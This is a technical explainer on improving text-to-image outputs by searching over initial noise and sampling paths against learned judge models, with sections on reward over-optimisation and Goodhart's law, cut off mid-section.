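# Improving generated images by hill-climbing against a learned judge

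## The image generator, the judge and the search loop

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. One prompt can produce any number of pictures of varying quality, and ordinarily the user chooses among them. A second neural network, the judge, can do this instead. It takes in a picture, and usually the prompt, and returns a score meant to predict how good people would find the picture. A computer can then search for pictures with higher scores without changing the generator. Researchers call this inference-time search, or inference-time scaling, because the extra computing goes into using a trained model rather than training one.

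### From noise to picture

Most image generators today are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow models. Training a diffusion model begins with spoiling pictures. The training program takes an image and mixes in random noise:

noisy image = √a × image + √(1 − a) × noise

Here a ranges from 1, where the image is unchanged, to almost 0, where only static remains. The network receives the noisy image and learns to predict the added noise.

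Generation reverses this process, starting from an array of random numbers called the initial noise. The network predicts the noise, and subtracting that prediction gives a rough estimate of a clean picture. A routine called the sampler moves the array slightly towards that estimate, then calls the network again and repeats. The network receives the prompt at every step. The picture's layout emerges in the early steps, and fine detail appears last.

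Early diffusion samplers took as many as 1,000 steps and added fresh noise along the way, so the same starting noise could produce very different pictures. *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (Song, Meng and Ermon, 2020) writes each step as a sum of three terms: the current estimate of the clean picture, a term pointing back towards the current noisy image, and fresh noise of adjustable strength. Setting that strength to zero requires no retraining and leaves the initial noise as the only source of chance, so the same initial noise and prompt always give the same picture. In many cases, 20 steps gave the same high-level features as 1,000, with small differences in detail.

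Flow models reach the same place by a simpler rule. McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, describe a network that outputs a velocity, meaning the direction in which every number in the array should move next:

next image = current image + step length × velocity

Their experiments used 40 such steps. Nothing in the rule is random, although a designer can add fresh noise back in.

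Ye, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Evolution Search*, treat both families as one mathematical object, a function:

picture = G(initial noise, prompt)

G includes the weights, the sampler and the number of steps, all of which are fixed. *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2026) also starts from this fact, but addresses the reverse problem of recovering the noise that produced a given image.

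A search program can therefore store a good initial noise, return to it, and try others close to it. Trying nearby noises is worthwhile only if they produce similar pictures, and to a useful degree they do. When Song and colleagues moved gradually from one initial noise to another, the pictures also changed gradually, and the ones in between still made sense. However, some changes to the noise affect the picture much more than others. Ye and colleagues changed the initial noise of Stable Diffusion XL by the same amount in each of eight frequency bands, over 100 prompts. Coarse, slowly varying changes rearranged the picture. Finer changes had less effect, and the finest had hardly any visible effect. A search that moves equally in all directions therefore spends much of its effort on barely visible changes.

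### Five kinds of judge

The oldest kind of judge in common use measures how well a picture matches a text. It rests on CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million images and captions from the web. CLIP has one network for images and one for text, each of which outputs a list of numbers, and training pulls the two lists together for true pairs and apart for mismatched ones. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned this into a score:

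CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cosine similarity, 0)

The cosine measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. The 2.5 only rescales the score. Raw values ran from about zero to about 0.4, and multiplying stretches them over the range from 0 to 1. Hessel and colleagues designed the score to grade captions of photographs, but image-generation researchers use it to grade the picture against the caption. CLIP wasn't trained to judge which pictures are attractive, so CLIPScore measures how well a picture matches its caption but hardly measures its beauty.

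Aesthetic predictors have the opposite gap. The one Schuhmann released in *LAION-Aesthetics* (2022) never receives the prompt, as *ReNO* (2024) points out, so a lovely picture of the wrong thing loses no marks. Schuhmann trained it on answers to the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" The second version used 176,000 ratings of AI-made images, 15,000 logos and 250,000 photographs from a photo-contest site. The model is a weighted sum of the numbers CLIP produces from an image. Larger networks predicted the ratings slightly better, but Schuhmann kept the simple model because the team thought its rankings looked best. The predictor has also influenced the training of a generator it grades, since the developers of the first Stable Diffusion trained that model on images the predictor had scored 5 or higher.

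A third kind of judge learns from people's choices between pictures made for the same prompt. In *ImageReward*, by Xu, Liu and colleagues, trained annotators rated each image on fit to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked four to nine images per prompt. The rankings produced 136,892 comparisons over 8,878 prompts. The judge, also called ImageReward, builds on BLIP, another model of images and text.

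*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected preferences from ordinary users. Visitors to a web app typed a prompt, saw two pictures and clicked on the one they preferred or declared a tie. The team adjusted a large version of CLIP on 583,747 of these examples to make PickScore. It predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, on a measure that gives half credit for some ties and on which random guessing gets 56.8%. Human experts got 68.0%. These experts were friends and colleagues of the researchers and, unlike the users, did not know what the person writing the prompt had in mind, so PickScore's lead over them is weaker evidence of superhuman judgment than it seems. The result also suggests a rough limit on accuracy, because a picture and a prompt do not contain everything that drives a person's choice.

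The Human Preference Score (HPS) is a series of judges of this type. For the third version, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, assembled 1.17 million comparisons and included real photographs as an upper bound on quality. For most of the material, 9 to 19 annotators looked at each pair. They agreed with one another 76.5% of the time on average, against 59.9% in the previous dataset. For training, the team kept only pairs on which confidence in the annotators' agreement exceeded 95%, so the judge learned mainly from clear cases.

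Object detectors make narrower checks. *GenEval* (2023) combines a detector, which draws boxes around the things it recognises, with a colour classifier. Given "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", the program looks for one box of each kind and compares their positions. All 553 prompts in the test ask for facts of this kind, and *RAISE* (2026) groups them under six headings, such as counting, colours and position. The results are easy to interpret, but they cover only the kinds of object the detector can recognise, so GenEval can count the people in a picture but not their fingers.

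The newest judges are vision-language models, general-purpose systems that take in images and text and answer in text. The simplest way to use one is to ask it for a score. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash grade each picture from 0 to 100 on accuracy to the prompt, originality, visual quality, internal consistency and emotional resonance, and averaged the five grades. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead asked the model "Is this a good image of", followed by the prompt, and used the probability it assigned to "Yes" as the score. One can also show the model two pictures and ask which is better. This gives no score, but hill-climbing only requires knowing whether the new candidate beats the old one.

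The kinds of judge overlap. HPSv3, for example, is itself a vision-language model from the Qwen family, with a small extra network trained on human comparisons.

### How choices become a score

People find it easier to say which of two pictures they like more than to give either a mark out of ten, but a search needs to rank many pictures. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. It gives each picture a score s and links scores to choices by

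P(a beats b) = sigmoid(s(a) − s(b)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of 1 means that image a wins about 73% of the time, a lead of 2 about 88% and a lead of 3 about 95%. In an illustration from Xu and colleagues, four paintings of an ocean score 0.6, 0.3, −1.4 and −2.0. The first should beat the second in 57% of comparisons and the last in 93%, according to the formula.

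Training fits the scores to the recorded choices. For every pair the program computes

loss = −log sigmoid(s(winner) − s(loser))

and adjusts the network to bring the average down. If the judge already puts the winner 3 points ahead, the loss is about 0.05 and little changes. If it has the winner 3 points behind, the loss is about 3.05 and the correction is large. One ranking supplies many such pairs, up to 36 from nine images. Kirstain and colleagues wrote their version as a softmax, e^s(a) / (e^s(a) + e^s(b)), which is the same formula rearranged, and trained tied pairs towards an even chance. HPSv3 replaces each single score with a bell curve that has a centre and a width, then averages the sigmoid over both curves, so that a doubtful pair need not force a confident verdict.

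Only differences between scores matter in the formula, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing. Both pictures in a training pair come from the same prompt, so the comparisons would fit equally well if all the scores for one prompt rose by the same amount. The formula therefore gives no basis for comparing a 1.2 on one prompt with a 0.8 on another. The gap between two scores depends only on what share of people prefer each picture. If 70 people in 100 prefer picture a, the gap is ln(70/30), about 0.85, whether their preference is mild or strong. This means a slight improvement that everyone notices can raise the score more than a large one that divides opinion.

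### The loop

With a generator and a judge in place, the search itself is short:

1. Propose a candidate, for instance a slightly altered copy of the best initial noise so far.
2. Run the generator to get the picture.
3. Score the picture with the judge.
4. Keep the candidate if it beats the current best, discard it if not, and go back to the first step until the budget runs out.

For a fixed prompt, the search maximizes s(G(z, prompt)) over the noise z, where G is the image generator and s is the judge's score. Hill-climbing follows the four steps as written. Random search draws each proposal independently, and gradient ascent computes which direction to move z instead of trying random changes.

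The second step usually takes nearly all the compute. The standard unit is the function evaluation, one forward pass of the generator's network. Ma, Tong and colleagues used 30 evaluations for each picture from FLUX.1-dev, an openly downloadable generator, so a search budget of 2,880 evaluations produced 96 candidates. Ye and colleagues instead count calls to the judge, one per finished picture, which measures how many candidates a search has tried but not how much compute each one took.

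A search can vary more than the initial noise. It can change the pixels of a finished picture directly, in which case the generator no longer constrains the result and only the judge's score determines what counts as an improvement. It can vary the sampling path by adding fresh noise partway through generation. McAllister and colleagues explain that the layout settles early, so noise added late replaces fine detail and leaves the composition alone. A search can also vary the prompt. Kirstain and colleagues added phrases such as "award-winning" and "highly detailed" to users' prompts and used judges to pick among the results. With an editing model, the search can vary the instruction for the next edit in the same way. The HPSv3 team also varied the generator, running several on the same prompt and continuing with the one whose pictures had the highest average score.

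The last option is to change the generator's weights through training, usually by reinforcement learning, to raise its average score over many prompts and initial noises. The training compute is needed only once, and the result affects every later image, for better or worse, whereas a search over noise doesn't change the model. Both methods use the same judge, with the same weaknesses.

### Score and quality

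The loop raises the judge's score, but people want target quality, meaning pictures that they like and that fit the prompt. McAllister and colleagues list typical aims, such as nicer composition or more expressive lighting, and note that no formula captures this "true reward", so every judge only approximates it.

Overfitting to the judge means gaining score in ways that do not carry over to target quality. Over-optimisation is the stage at which further search raises the score and lowers target quality. For example, when a pupil starts preparing for a French test, learning more words improves both the pupil's mark and their French. The pupil overfits when they notice that the longest multiple-choice answer is usually right and use this to raise their mark without learning more French. If they then give up reading French to drill old papers, their mark keeps rising while their French gets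 worse, which is over-optimisation.

A search can overfit without over-optimising. Part of the gain in the judge's score may not reflect better pictures, even though the pictures are still improving on balance. Overfitting is a reason to discount a reported gain, while over-optimisation is a reason to stop the search earlier.

The literature does not consistently distinguish reward hacking from over-optimisation. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking as optimising an imperfect stand-in in a way that makes the true objective worse, which is over-optimisation. Ma, Tong and colleagues use "verifier hacking" more loosely. In one of their cases, a search guided by image classifiers chose pictures that scored higher individually, but the collection lost variety, which a judge that scores one picture at a time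 cannot detect.

Detecting either problem takes a measure of quality that the search did not use. The most direct is to ask people which pictures they prefer. An easier substitute is a held-out judge, which scores the final pictures but plays no part in finding them. A held-out judge can miss the problem if it has the same weaknesses as the judge used in the search. CLIPScore, PickScore and the LAION aesthetic predictor may share weaknesses because they all build on versions of CLIP.

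## How the search procedures work

Search procedures differ mainly in how they propose the next candidate. A program can draw new noise each time, alter the best noise so far, combine several good noises, or follow the derivative of the judge's score. Other methods score pictures before they are finished. Giving every method the same budget of 2,880 function evaluations, enough for 96 pictures at 30 evaluations each, makes them easier to compare.

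### Random search

1. Draw N independent noises.
2. Generate a picture from each.
3. Score the pictures and keep the best.

This procedure needs just a generator that accepts different noise samples and a judge that can rank the resulting images. Its only setting is N, the number of images generated. The images don't depend on one another, so a computer with enough memory can make them all at once.

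The weakness of this search is that it doesn't use earlier results to guide later pictures. After N pictures, the chance that the next one beats them all is 1/(N + 1), because each of the N + 1 pictures is equally likely to be the best. After 96 pictures, that chance is about 1%. Generating another 96 gives only an even chance of any improvement.

### Hill-climbing on the noise

Ma and colleagues call their version zero-order search, because it uses scores but no derivatives:

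1. Draw one noise at random as the starting point, or pivot.
2. Make N neighbours by changing the pivot slightly in random ways.
3. Generate and score a picture from each neighbour.
4. Make the best neighbour the new pivot and return to step 2.

These steps move the pivot even if every neighbour scores lower than the current pivot. A strict hill-climb moves only when a neighbour scores higher. Either way, the program should store the highest-scoring image from the whole run.

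The common budget allows 24 rounds of 4 candidates (24 × 4 × 30 = 2,880), the same computation as random search over 96 images. If the first four candidates are independent noises, the best of them can serve as the pivot without extra computation. Ma and colleagues used two neighbours on FLUX.1-dev, so the same budget allowed 48 rounds. More neighbours give a better choice of direction in each round but leave fewer rounds. In their tests on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, using more than four neighbours hardly helped. The rounds have to run one after another, so on hardware that could make all 96 images at once, random search would finish in one pass and the hill-climb would need 24.

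A hill-climb can get stuck at a local optimum, a noise that scores higher than everything near it although better noises exist elsewhere. A failed round doesn't prove this has happened. When steps are so small that the score changes almost linearly, half of all directions raise the score, so four random neighbours will all score lower one time in sixteen even when the search isn't at a local optimum.

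Step size also matters. Very small steps waste pictures on barely visible changes, while very large ones turn the procedure back into random search. On ImageNet, Ma and colleagues found small steps slightly worse and less efficient. Their largest steps raised the classifier-based quality score most, but after about 1,000 evaluations the chosen pictures began to lose variety.

### Keeping the noise the right length

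To make Gaussian noise, a program draws each number independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) starts a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels from 4 × 128 × 128 = 65,536 such numbers. The length of this array is the square root of the sum of the squares. Each square averages 1, so the squared length averages 65,536 and the length is close to 256, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Nearly all Gaussian noise of this size therefore lies in a thin shell of radius 256, and training prepared the generator for noise from that shell.

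The obvious way to make a neighbour leaves the shell. Let n be the current noise, z a fresh Gaussian array and e the size of the step:

new noise = n + e z

In so many dimensions, two independent arrays are almost exactly perpendicular, so by Pythagoras' theorem each step adds e² × 65,536 to the squared length. With e = 0.1, the length after t accepted steps is about 256 × √(1 + 0.01t), which gives 262 after 5 steps, 280 after 20 and 362 after 100. The length after 5 steps is nine standard deviations too long.

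Schweiger, Cremers and Ram (2026), in *Trust-Region Noise Search for Black-Box Alignment of Diffusion and Flow Models*, tested how large perturbations can get before they spoil the picture. Their perturbations have an adjustable width w and a standard deviation of w/√12. Visible noise appeared once the width passed about 1.6. A perturbation of that width lengthens the array by about 10% if it changes every number. When they changed only 5% of the numbers, pictures stayed coherent up to a width of 6.4, which lengthens the array by about 8%. The total lengthening is nearly the same even though the widths differ by a factor of four, which suggests that the overall length matters more than the size of any single change.

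A small correction solves the problem:

new noise = √(1 − e²) n + e z

The first term is now scaled down to keep the variance of each number at (1 − e²) + e² = 1, so the result is again standard Gaussian noise, with a length close to 256. With e = 0.1, the pivot keeps 99.5% of its weight in each step. After 100 steps, about 60% of the original noise remains and the length is still about 256, whereas plain addition would have increased it to 362.

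Geometrically, this step is a rotation. If e is the sine of an angle, √(1 − e²) is its cosine, and the noise turns by that angle towards z. A step of 0.1 turns it by 5.7 degrees. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Evolutionary Algorithms* (Jajal, Thiruvathukal and colleagues, 2025) uses more general rotations. Its search alters a square matrix freely, then uses a standard method called QR factorisation to extract a matrix that changes directions but not lengths. Multiplying the starting noise by this matrix therefore keeps it on the shell. This takes a lot of computation, because a full matrix for 65,536 numbers has 4.3 billion entries.

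A simpler option is to add the perturbation and then rescale the whole array to length 256. Schweiger and colleagues say their noise-search methods rescale candidates this way, but the steps they print for trust-region search, described below, omit the rescaling.

An array needs the right length to resemble noise, but the right length is not enough. An array in which every number is 1 has a length of exactly 256 and is nothing like noise. A search that keeps pushing in one direction can build up such a pattern while the length stays correct.

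### Populations of candidates

A hill-climb bets everything on one pivot. Evolutionary algorithms keep a whole population of candidates, and a genetic algorithm also recombines them. Jajal and colleagues describe these steps:

1. Draw a population of independent noises, 16 in their experiments.
2. Generate and score a picture from each.
3. Select parents, for instance by taking a few candidates at random and choosing the best.
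4. Build each child by copying every number from one parent or the other at random.
5. Change the children slightly, then return to step 2 with the new generation.

The common budget pays for six generations of 16.

The copying in step 4 keeps the noise at about the right length. Jajal and colleagues prove that a child of two independent Gaussian parents is itself standard Gaussian noise, because each of its numbers comes from a standard bell curve. Averaging two independent parents would give a length of about 181 instead of the usual 256. The proof doesn't strictly apply after the first generation, when the parents are no longer independent, but the child's expected squared length is still a weighted average of the parents' squared lengths. Step 5 is riskier because it adds noise without compensating for the extra length, and the researchers keep those changes to a standard deviation of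 about 0.1.

The genetic algorithm's jumps start large and shrink as the search proceeds. A child of two unrelated parents differs from each of them in about half its numbers. As the population fills with relatives, the same copying changes less and less. The search therefore explores widely at first and makes fine adjustments later, but it can no longer explore once the population consists of near-copies. In the experiments of Jajal and colleagues, the spread of scores within the population fell quickly, and the pictures came to look alike. Stronger selection made this happen sooner.

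Evolution strategies replace the population with a probability distribution:

1. Choose a centre and a spread for the distribution.
2. Draw a batch of noises from it.
3. Generate and score the pictures.
4. Move the centre towards the noises that scored well, adjust the spread and repeat.

The batch of scores gives a rough estimate of the uphill direction without requiring a derivative from the judge. The program needs to store only the centre and the spread, and can draw as many further candidates as the user wants.

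A starting distribution centred at zero with a spread of 1 reproduces ordinary Gaussian noise, but Jajal and colleagues found that a few updates pushed new samples off the shell. They instead centred the distribution on a random noise sample and began with a small spread. SNES, one of the strategies they tested, kept a moderate variety of scores throughout 50 rounds. It improved more slowly than the genetic algorithm at first and took more than 15 rounds to overtake zero-order search.

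The best-known evolution strategy, CMA-ES, also learns which numbers should change together. It stores these relationships in a table, which for SDXL would again have 4.3 billion entries. Schweiger and colleagues therefore used a reduced version that ignores the relationships and learns only a separate step size for each number.

### Trust regions: a step size that adapts

A fixed step is rarely right for a whole search. Long steps help while there is much to gain, and shorter ones help near a peak. Schweiger and colleagues adapt the step to recent results, using a method from the optimisation of expensive functions. A trust region is the area around a good noise within which the program looks for improvements:

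1. Spend about 20% of the budget on random search. Make the best k noises the centres of k regions, each with a width of 0.8.
2. Around each centre, propose candidates by changing a random share of the numbers, between 10% and 90%, by amounts that match the region's width.
3. Generate and score the pictures.
4. After three successes in a row, multiply a region's width by 1.5, up to a limit of 2.4. After three failures in a row, divide it by 1.5, down to a limit of 0.05.
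5. Move the centres to the best k noises found anywhere so far, and return to step 2.

If a region fails repeatedly from the start, its width falls from 0.8 to 0.53 after three failures and 0.36 after six, and reaches the minimum after 21. If it keeps failing there, the program resets the width and moves the region to one of the best noises found elsewhere, so the search can escape a local optimum. For images, the team used 15 regions and a budget of 400 pictures per prompt. On the common budget of 96 pictures, random search would produce the first 19.

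The original method fits a statistical model that predicts promising points. Schweiger and colleagues dropped the model because it contributed little, which they attributed to how irregularly the score varies with the noise. They also found that moving the regions' centres to the best noises overall worked better than keeping the regions apart.

Adapting the width seems to account for only a small part of the gain. With Stable Diffusion 1.5 and ImageReward as the judge, random search reached an average score of 1.44 and zero-order search 1.50. Trust-region search reached 1.60 with a fixed width and 1.62 with an adaptive one. Most of its advantage over zero-order search therefore came from the other differences, including the longer random start, the multiple centres and the partial changes.

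These local methods all depend on similar starting noise producing similar images, and adding fresh noise during sampling weakens that link. When the team switched to a sampler that adds fresh noise, trust-region search's lead over random search shrank from about 0.18 to 0.07.

### Searching only the coarse part of the noise

Ye and colleagues exploit the stronger effect of coarse changes in Spectral Evolution Search, an evolution strategy that leaves the fine part of the noise alone:

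1. Draw one noise and split it into a coarse part and fine detail with a wavelet transform. Each level of the transform halves the width and height of the coarse part.
2. Freeze the fine detail.
3. Draw 10 coarse parts from a bell-curve distribution, join each to the frozen detail, and generate and score the pictures.
4. Take the best five found so far. Set the distribution's centre and spread to their mean and variance, and return to step 3.
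5. When the budget runs out, draw the final coarse part from the latest distribution.

Each level leaves a quarter as many numbers to search. Four levels, the default, reduce SDXL's 65,536 numbers to 256.

The coarse part controls layout because a picture has most of its power at low frequencies, in broad areas of light, dark and colour, while noise has equal power at every frequency. During sampling, the array is α × picture + σ × noise, with α rising and σ falling. The ratio of picture power to noise power at frequency f is then α²P(f)/σ², where P(f) is the picture's power at that frequency. An ideal noise-removing network keeps a frequency when this ratio is high and suppresses it when the ratio is low.

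Now follow a small change in the initial noise at frequency f. While noise dominates, the network treats the change as more noise, and it shrinks in step with σ. Once the picture dominates, the network treats it as part of the picture and preserves it. The switch comes when σ/α equals √P(f). At low frequencies P(f) is large, so the switch comes early, before the change has shrunk much. At high frequencies it comes late, when little of the change is left. Adding up the two phases gives

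final effect of the change ∝ √P(f) ∝ f^(−β/2)

where β measures how fast a picture's power falls with frequency. Ye and colleagues measured a β of 1.29 in the compressed arrays that SDXL works with. Doubling the frequency should therefore cut the effect to about 64%, and a change eight times finer should have about 26% of the effect. The derivation treats the network as ideal and assumes that frequencies don't influence one another, neither of which is strictly true. Even so, the sensitivity they measured in SDXL fell along a curve of this shape.

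A further test checked whether the choice of frequencies matters or only the number of values searched. With the LAION aesthetic predictor as the judge, searching the coarse part reached a score of 6.49, compared with 5.96 for searching all frequencies and 5.66 for searching a random set of directions of the same size as the coarse part. Searching fewer numbers evidently helps only if they are the influential ones. Reducing the search too far also hurts, as six levels, which leave just 16 numbers, did worse than four.

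The method can still produce arrays unlike those the generator was trained on without changing the array's overall length much. If the coarse part grew to twice its proper length, the length of the whole array would increase only from 256 to about 257.5. To guard against this, a program has to check the coarse part's length separately.

Ye and colleagues also shortened the time needed to generate each candidate. During the search, they replaced SDXL's usual 50 steps with a 4-step generator that produces a rough version of the same picture, and they used the full procedure only for the final one. This saved about 85% of the time. The shortcut works as long as the judge ranks the rough pictures in nearly the same order as it would rank the finished ones.

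### Following the judge's derivative

The methods so far learn one number per picture. Gradient ascent learns far more, because the derivative shows how the score would respond to a tiny change in each of the 65,536 numbers:

1. Draw a starting noise.
2. Generate a picture and score it.
3. Work backwards through the judge and every sampling step to find the derivative of the score with respect to the noise.
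4. Move the noise a short way in that direction, correct its length and return to step 2.

Gradient-based search requires access to the internals of both the image generator and the judge, and a score that changes smoothly. A commercial vision-language model that returns a score through a web service can't provide a derivative, and neither can a simple preference between two images.

Long sampling chains also cause problems with memory and stability. Working backwards requires the intermediate results of every step, which can take too much memory to store. The usual remedy is to discard most of them and recompute them when needed. Ma and colleagues estimate that one round then takes three times as much computation as generating the picture, so the common budget allows 32 rounds. The derivative can be unstable because it is a product of one factor per step. Over 30 steps, the signal would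 grow 237-fold if each factor enlarged it by 20%, and shrink to about a thousandth if each reduced it by 20%.

Three methods deal with these problems differently, and Jajal and colleagues describe the first two. Direct Optimization of Diffusion Latents (DOODL) uses networks that can run in reverse, so it can recompute earlier results instead of storing them. After each step, DOODL rescales the noise to its original length. Direct Noise Optimization (DNO) also follows the derivative, but can estimate it from trial changes when the judge doesn't provide it.

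*ReNO* avoids the long chain altogether by using generators that make a picture in a single step. It also corrects the length gently, by adding a term to the score:

K(n) = (d − 1) log ‖n‖ − ‖n‖²/2

‖n‖ is the length of the noise and d is how many numbers it contains. K is highest when the length equals √(d − 1), which is almost exactly 256 when d is 65,536. The program takes 50 steps, caps the size of each derivative and returns the highest-scoring picture from the whole run.

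With CLIPScore as the only judge, ReNO's experiments took 10 seconds and 10 GB of graphics memory per picture, while DOODL took 20 minutes and 40 GB. This gap reflects the generators as well as the search methods, because DOODL used a 50-step generator. With four judges at once, ReNO needed between 15 GB and 50 GB, depending on the generator.

Methods that get more information per round don't always do better with the same compute. On ImageNet, Ma and colleagues found that gradient ascent improved faster than zero-order search at first but had no clear advantage as compute increased. Jajal and colleagues found that DNO, a gradient method, fell behind evolutionary methods over 50 rounds, though they expect gradient methods to overtake them given enough time. Gradient ascent can also stop at a local optimum. Because it can adjust every number at once, it is especially good at finding changes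 that raise the score but ruin the picture.

### Searching along the sampling path

Finishing a picture that is clearly going wrong wastes computation. At each step, the network estimates the clean picture, and the judge can score that estimate as a preview. Early previews are blurry, and the judge was not trained on such pictures, so early scores are less reliable than final ones.

The version by Ma and colleagues, search over paths, works as follows:

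1. Draw N noises and run the sampler partway on each.
2. Make M copies of each unfinished picture and add different fresh noise to every copy.
3. Run the sampler on each copy until slightly less noise remains than before step 2.
4. Score the previews, keep the best N and return to step 2 until no noise remains.
5. Keep the best finished picture.

Each round adds noise and then removes slightly more than it added. In the reported settings, step 2 moved back 0.78 on the sampler's time scale by adding noise and step 3 moved forward 0.81 by removing it, so each round advanced the sampler by 0.03.

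Particle methods instead let a group of unfinished pictures, the particles, compete as sampling proceeds:

1. Run one sampling step on every particle, with fresh noise.
2. Score the previews.
3. Delete weak particles and duplicate strong ones, then return to step 1.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search*, give each particle a number of copies in proportion to its score:

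copies of particle k = K × f(k)^τ / (sum of f^τ over all particles), rounded

K is the number of particles, f is a particle's score (which must be positive), and τ sets how strongly selection favors high scores. For example, if four particles score 4, 2, 1.6 and 0.4, they get 2, 1, 1 and 0 copies with τ = 1. With τ = 2 they get 3, 1, 0 and 0, so three of the next four particles are copies of the highest-scoring one.

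Copying a particle is useful only if fresh noise then makes the copies diverge. With a deterministic sampler, all the copies would become the same picture, so in that case Zhang and colleagues delete weak particles without copying strong ones. Within the common budget, this method could start 192 pictures, run each for 10 steps, and run the best 48 for the remaining 20. This takes 192 × 10 + 48 × 20 = 2,880 evaluations and tries twice as many starting noises as random search, but it may discard a picture that scores poorly early and would have improved later. The judge must also produce at least 240 scores instead of 96.

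Search methods differ in which candidates compete with each other. In SVDD, as Ye and colleagues describe it, each particle produces several possible next steps and keeps one, so the particles never displace one another. Demon scores several possible noises at each step and blends them into one.

Tree search can also follow a single picture and turn back when it goes wrong. Zhang and colleagues set out a depth-first version:

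1. Run the sampler on one picture for as long as its preview scores stay above a threshold for each stage.
2. If a score falls below the threshold, add noise to return to an earlier stage, and try again from there.
3. Stop when the picture is finished or the program has turned back a set number of times.

The amount of computing depends on the prompt. An easy prompt may need a single pass, while a hard one triggers many retries. Thresholds are hard to choose when a judge's scores aren't comparable between prompts.

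Zhang and colleagues combine tree search with the gradient of the judge's score. They use the gradient to improve an unfinished image locally, and the tree search to provide other starting points when that local search stalls.

### Cost, local optima and variety

Schweiger and colleagues measured the computing resources that several procedures used with 50-step Stable Diffusion 1.5 and ImageReward. The procedures included two particle methods, FK Steering and DAS; Diffusion Tree Sampling, which searches promising branches more heavily; and OC-Flow, which uses derivatives to adjust the whole sampling path.

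| Procedure | Judge calls | Memory (GB) | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One picture, no search | 1 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Random search | 400 | 15.6 | 208 |
| Zero-order search | 400 | 15.6 | 215 |
| CMA-ES, reduced version | 400 | 15.7 | 227 |
| Trust-region search | 400 | 15.6 | 227 |
| FK Steering | 2,400 | 16.2 | 234 |
| DAS | 2,400 | 76.8 | 379 |
| Diffusion Tree Sampling | 503 | 11.9 | 925 |
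| OC-Flow | not given | 25.5 | 335 |

Choosing candidates cleverly adds little overhead. Trust-region search took 9% longer than random search for the same number of pictures. The 400-picture searches use more memory mostly because they make 20 pictures at a time, which also cuts the time per picture from 2.5 seconds to about half a second. Tree sampling was slow because many of its steps can't start until earlier ones finish. The particle methods called the judge six times as often, which adds little computation with a small judge such as ImageReward but would add a lot with a large vision-language model.

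Computing gradients takes more memory and time, particularly for several pictures at once. Jajal and colleagues found that DNO used 2.2 to 4.1 times as much memory as their evolutionary methods, and it ran out of memory on an 80 GB processor when handling 16 pictures together. Each DNO round also took 3.5 to 5.5 times as long for the same number of pictures.

The advantage of a simple hill-climb over random search is less clear. Zero-order search scored higher than random search in Schweiger's and Jajal's experiments, but lower in Ye's and in Ma's on FLUX.1-dev. The four teams used different step sizes, batch sizes and generators, any of which could explain the disagreement. A search around a single pivot also depends heavily on its starting point, while random search does not. The trust-region method is a compromise between the two, since it starts with random samples and then searches around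 several centres.

Within one run, candidates become alike as the search settles on a region. Genetic algorithms and particle methods are prone to this, and Schweiger and colleagues warn that trust-region search also ends up in one dominant region. For a user who wants a single picture, this matters only if it happens before the search has found a good one. For a user who wants a varied set, it is a serious drawback, and separate runs from different starting noise are safer.

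Separate runs can also converge on similar pictures because they all optimise for the same judge's score, but this doesn't always happen. ReNO compared pictures from 50 different starting noises for each prompt. With the one-step generator SD-Turbo, their average similarity fell from 0.77 before optimisation to 0.71 after, so the optimised pictures were more varied than the originals.

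## What theory predicts when an imperfect score is maximised

How much a search improves target quality depends on the judge's errors and on how far the search can move from the generator's usual pictures. A few simple models illustrate this.

### A judge with random errors

Suppose a generator makes many pictures for one prompt, and for each of them

score = quality + error

Quality and error are independent, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score is their sum, so its variance is 2 and its standard deviation is √2, about 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a standard bell curve averages 1.77, so the highest-scoring of 16 pictures has an expected score of 1.41 × 1.77, or about 2.50. Quality and error vary equally, so each contributes half of that on average, about 1.25.

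| Pictures | Expected top score | Quality of that picture | Quality with a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 256 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| 4,096 | 5.13 | 2.56 | 3.63 |

The score overstates the gain twofold, yet quality keeps rising, if ever more slowly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for independent bell curves, where V stands for variance:

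expected quality = average quality + (score − average score) × V(quality) / (V(quality) + V(error))

If the error has twice the variance of quality, only a third of the gain in score is real. That fraction is always positive, so random errors of this kind waste effort but never make further search harmful. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the overstatement to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

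The judge in this example would rank a random pair of pictures correctly 75% of the time. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2024) reports a best accuracy not far from that, 65–70%, for most judges trained on human preferences. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because individual human choices are noisy too.

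### Goodhart's law

The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, a name from economics. Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down once somebody relies on them for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) quotes the popular wording by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

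David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant split the law into four variants in 2018. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) defines them briefly, and each has a counterpart in image search:

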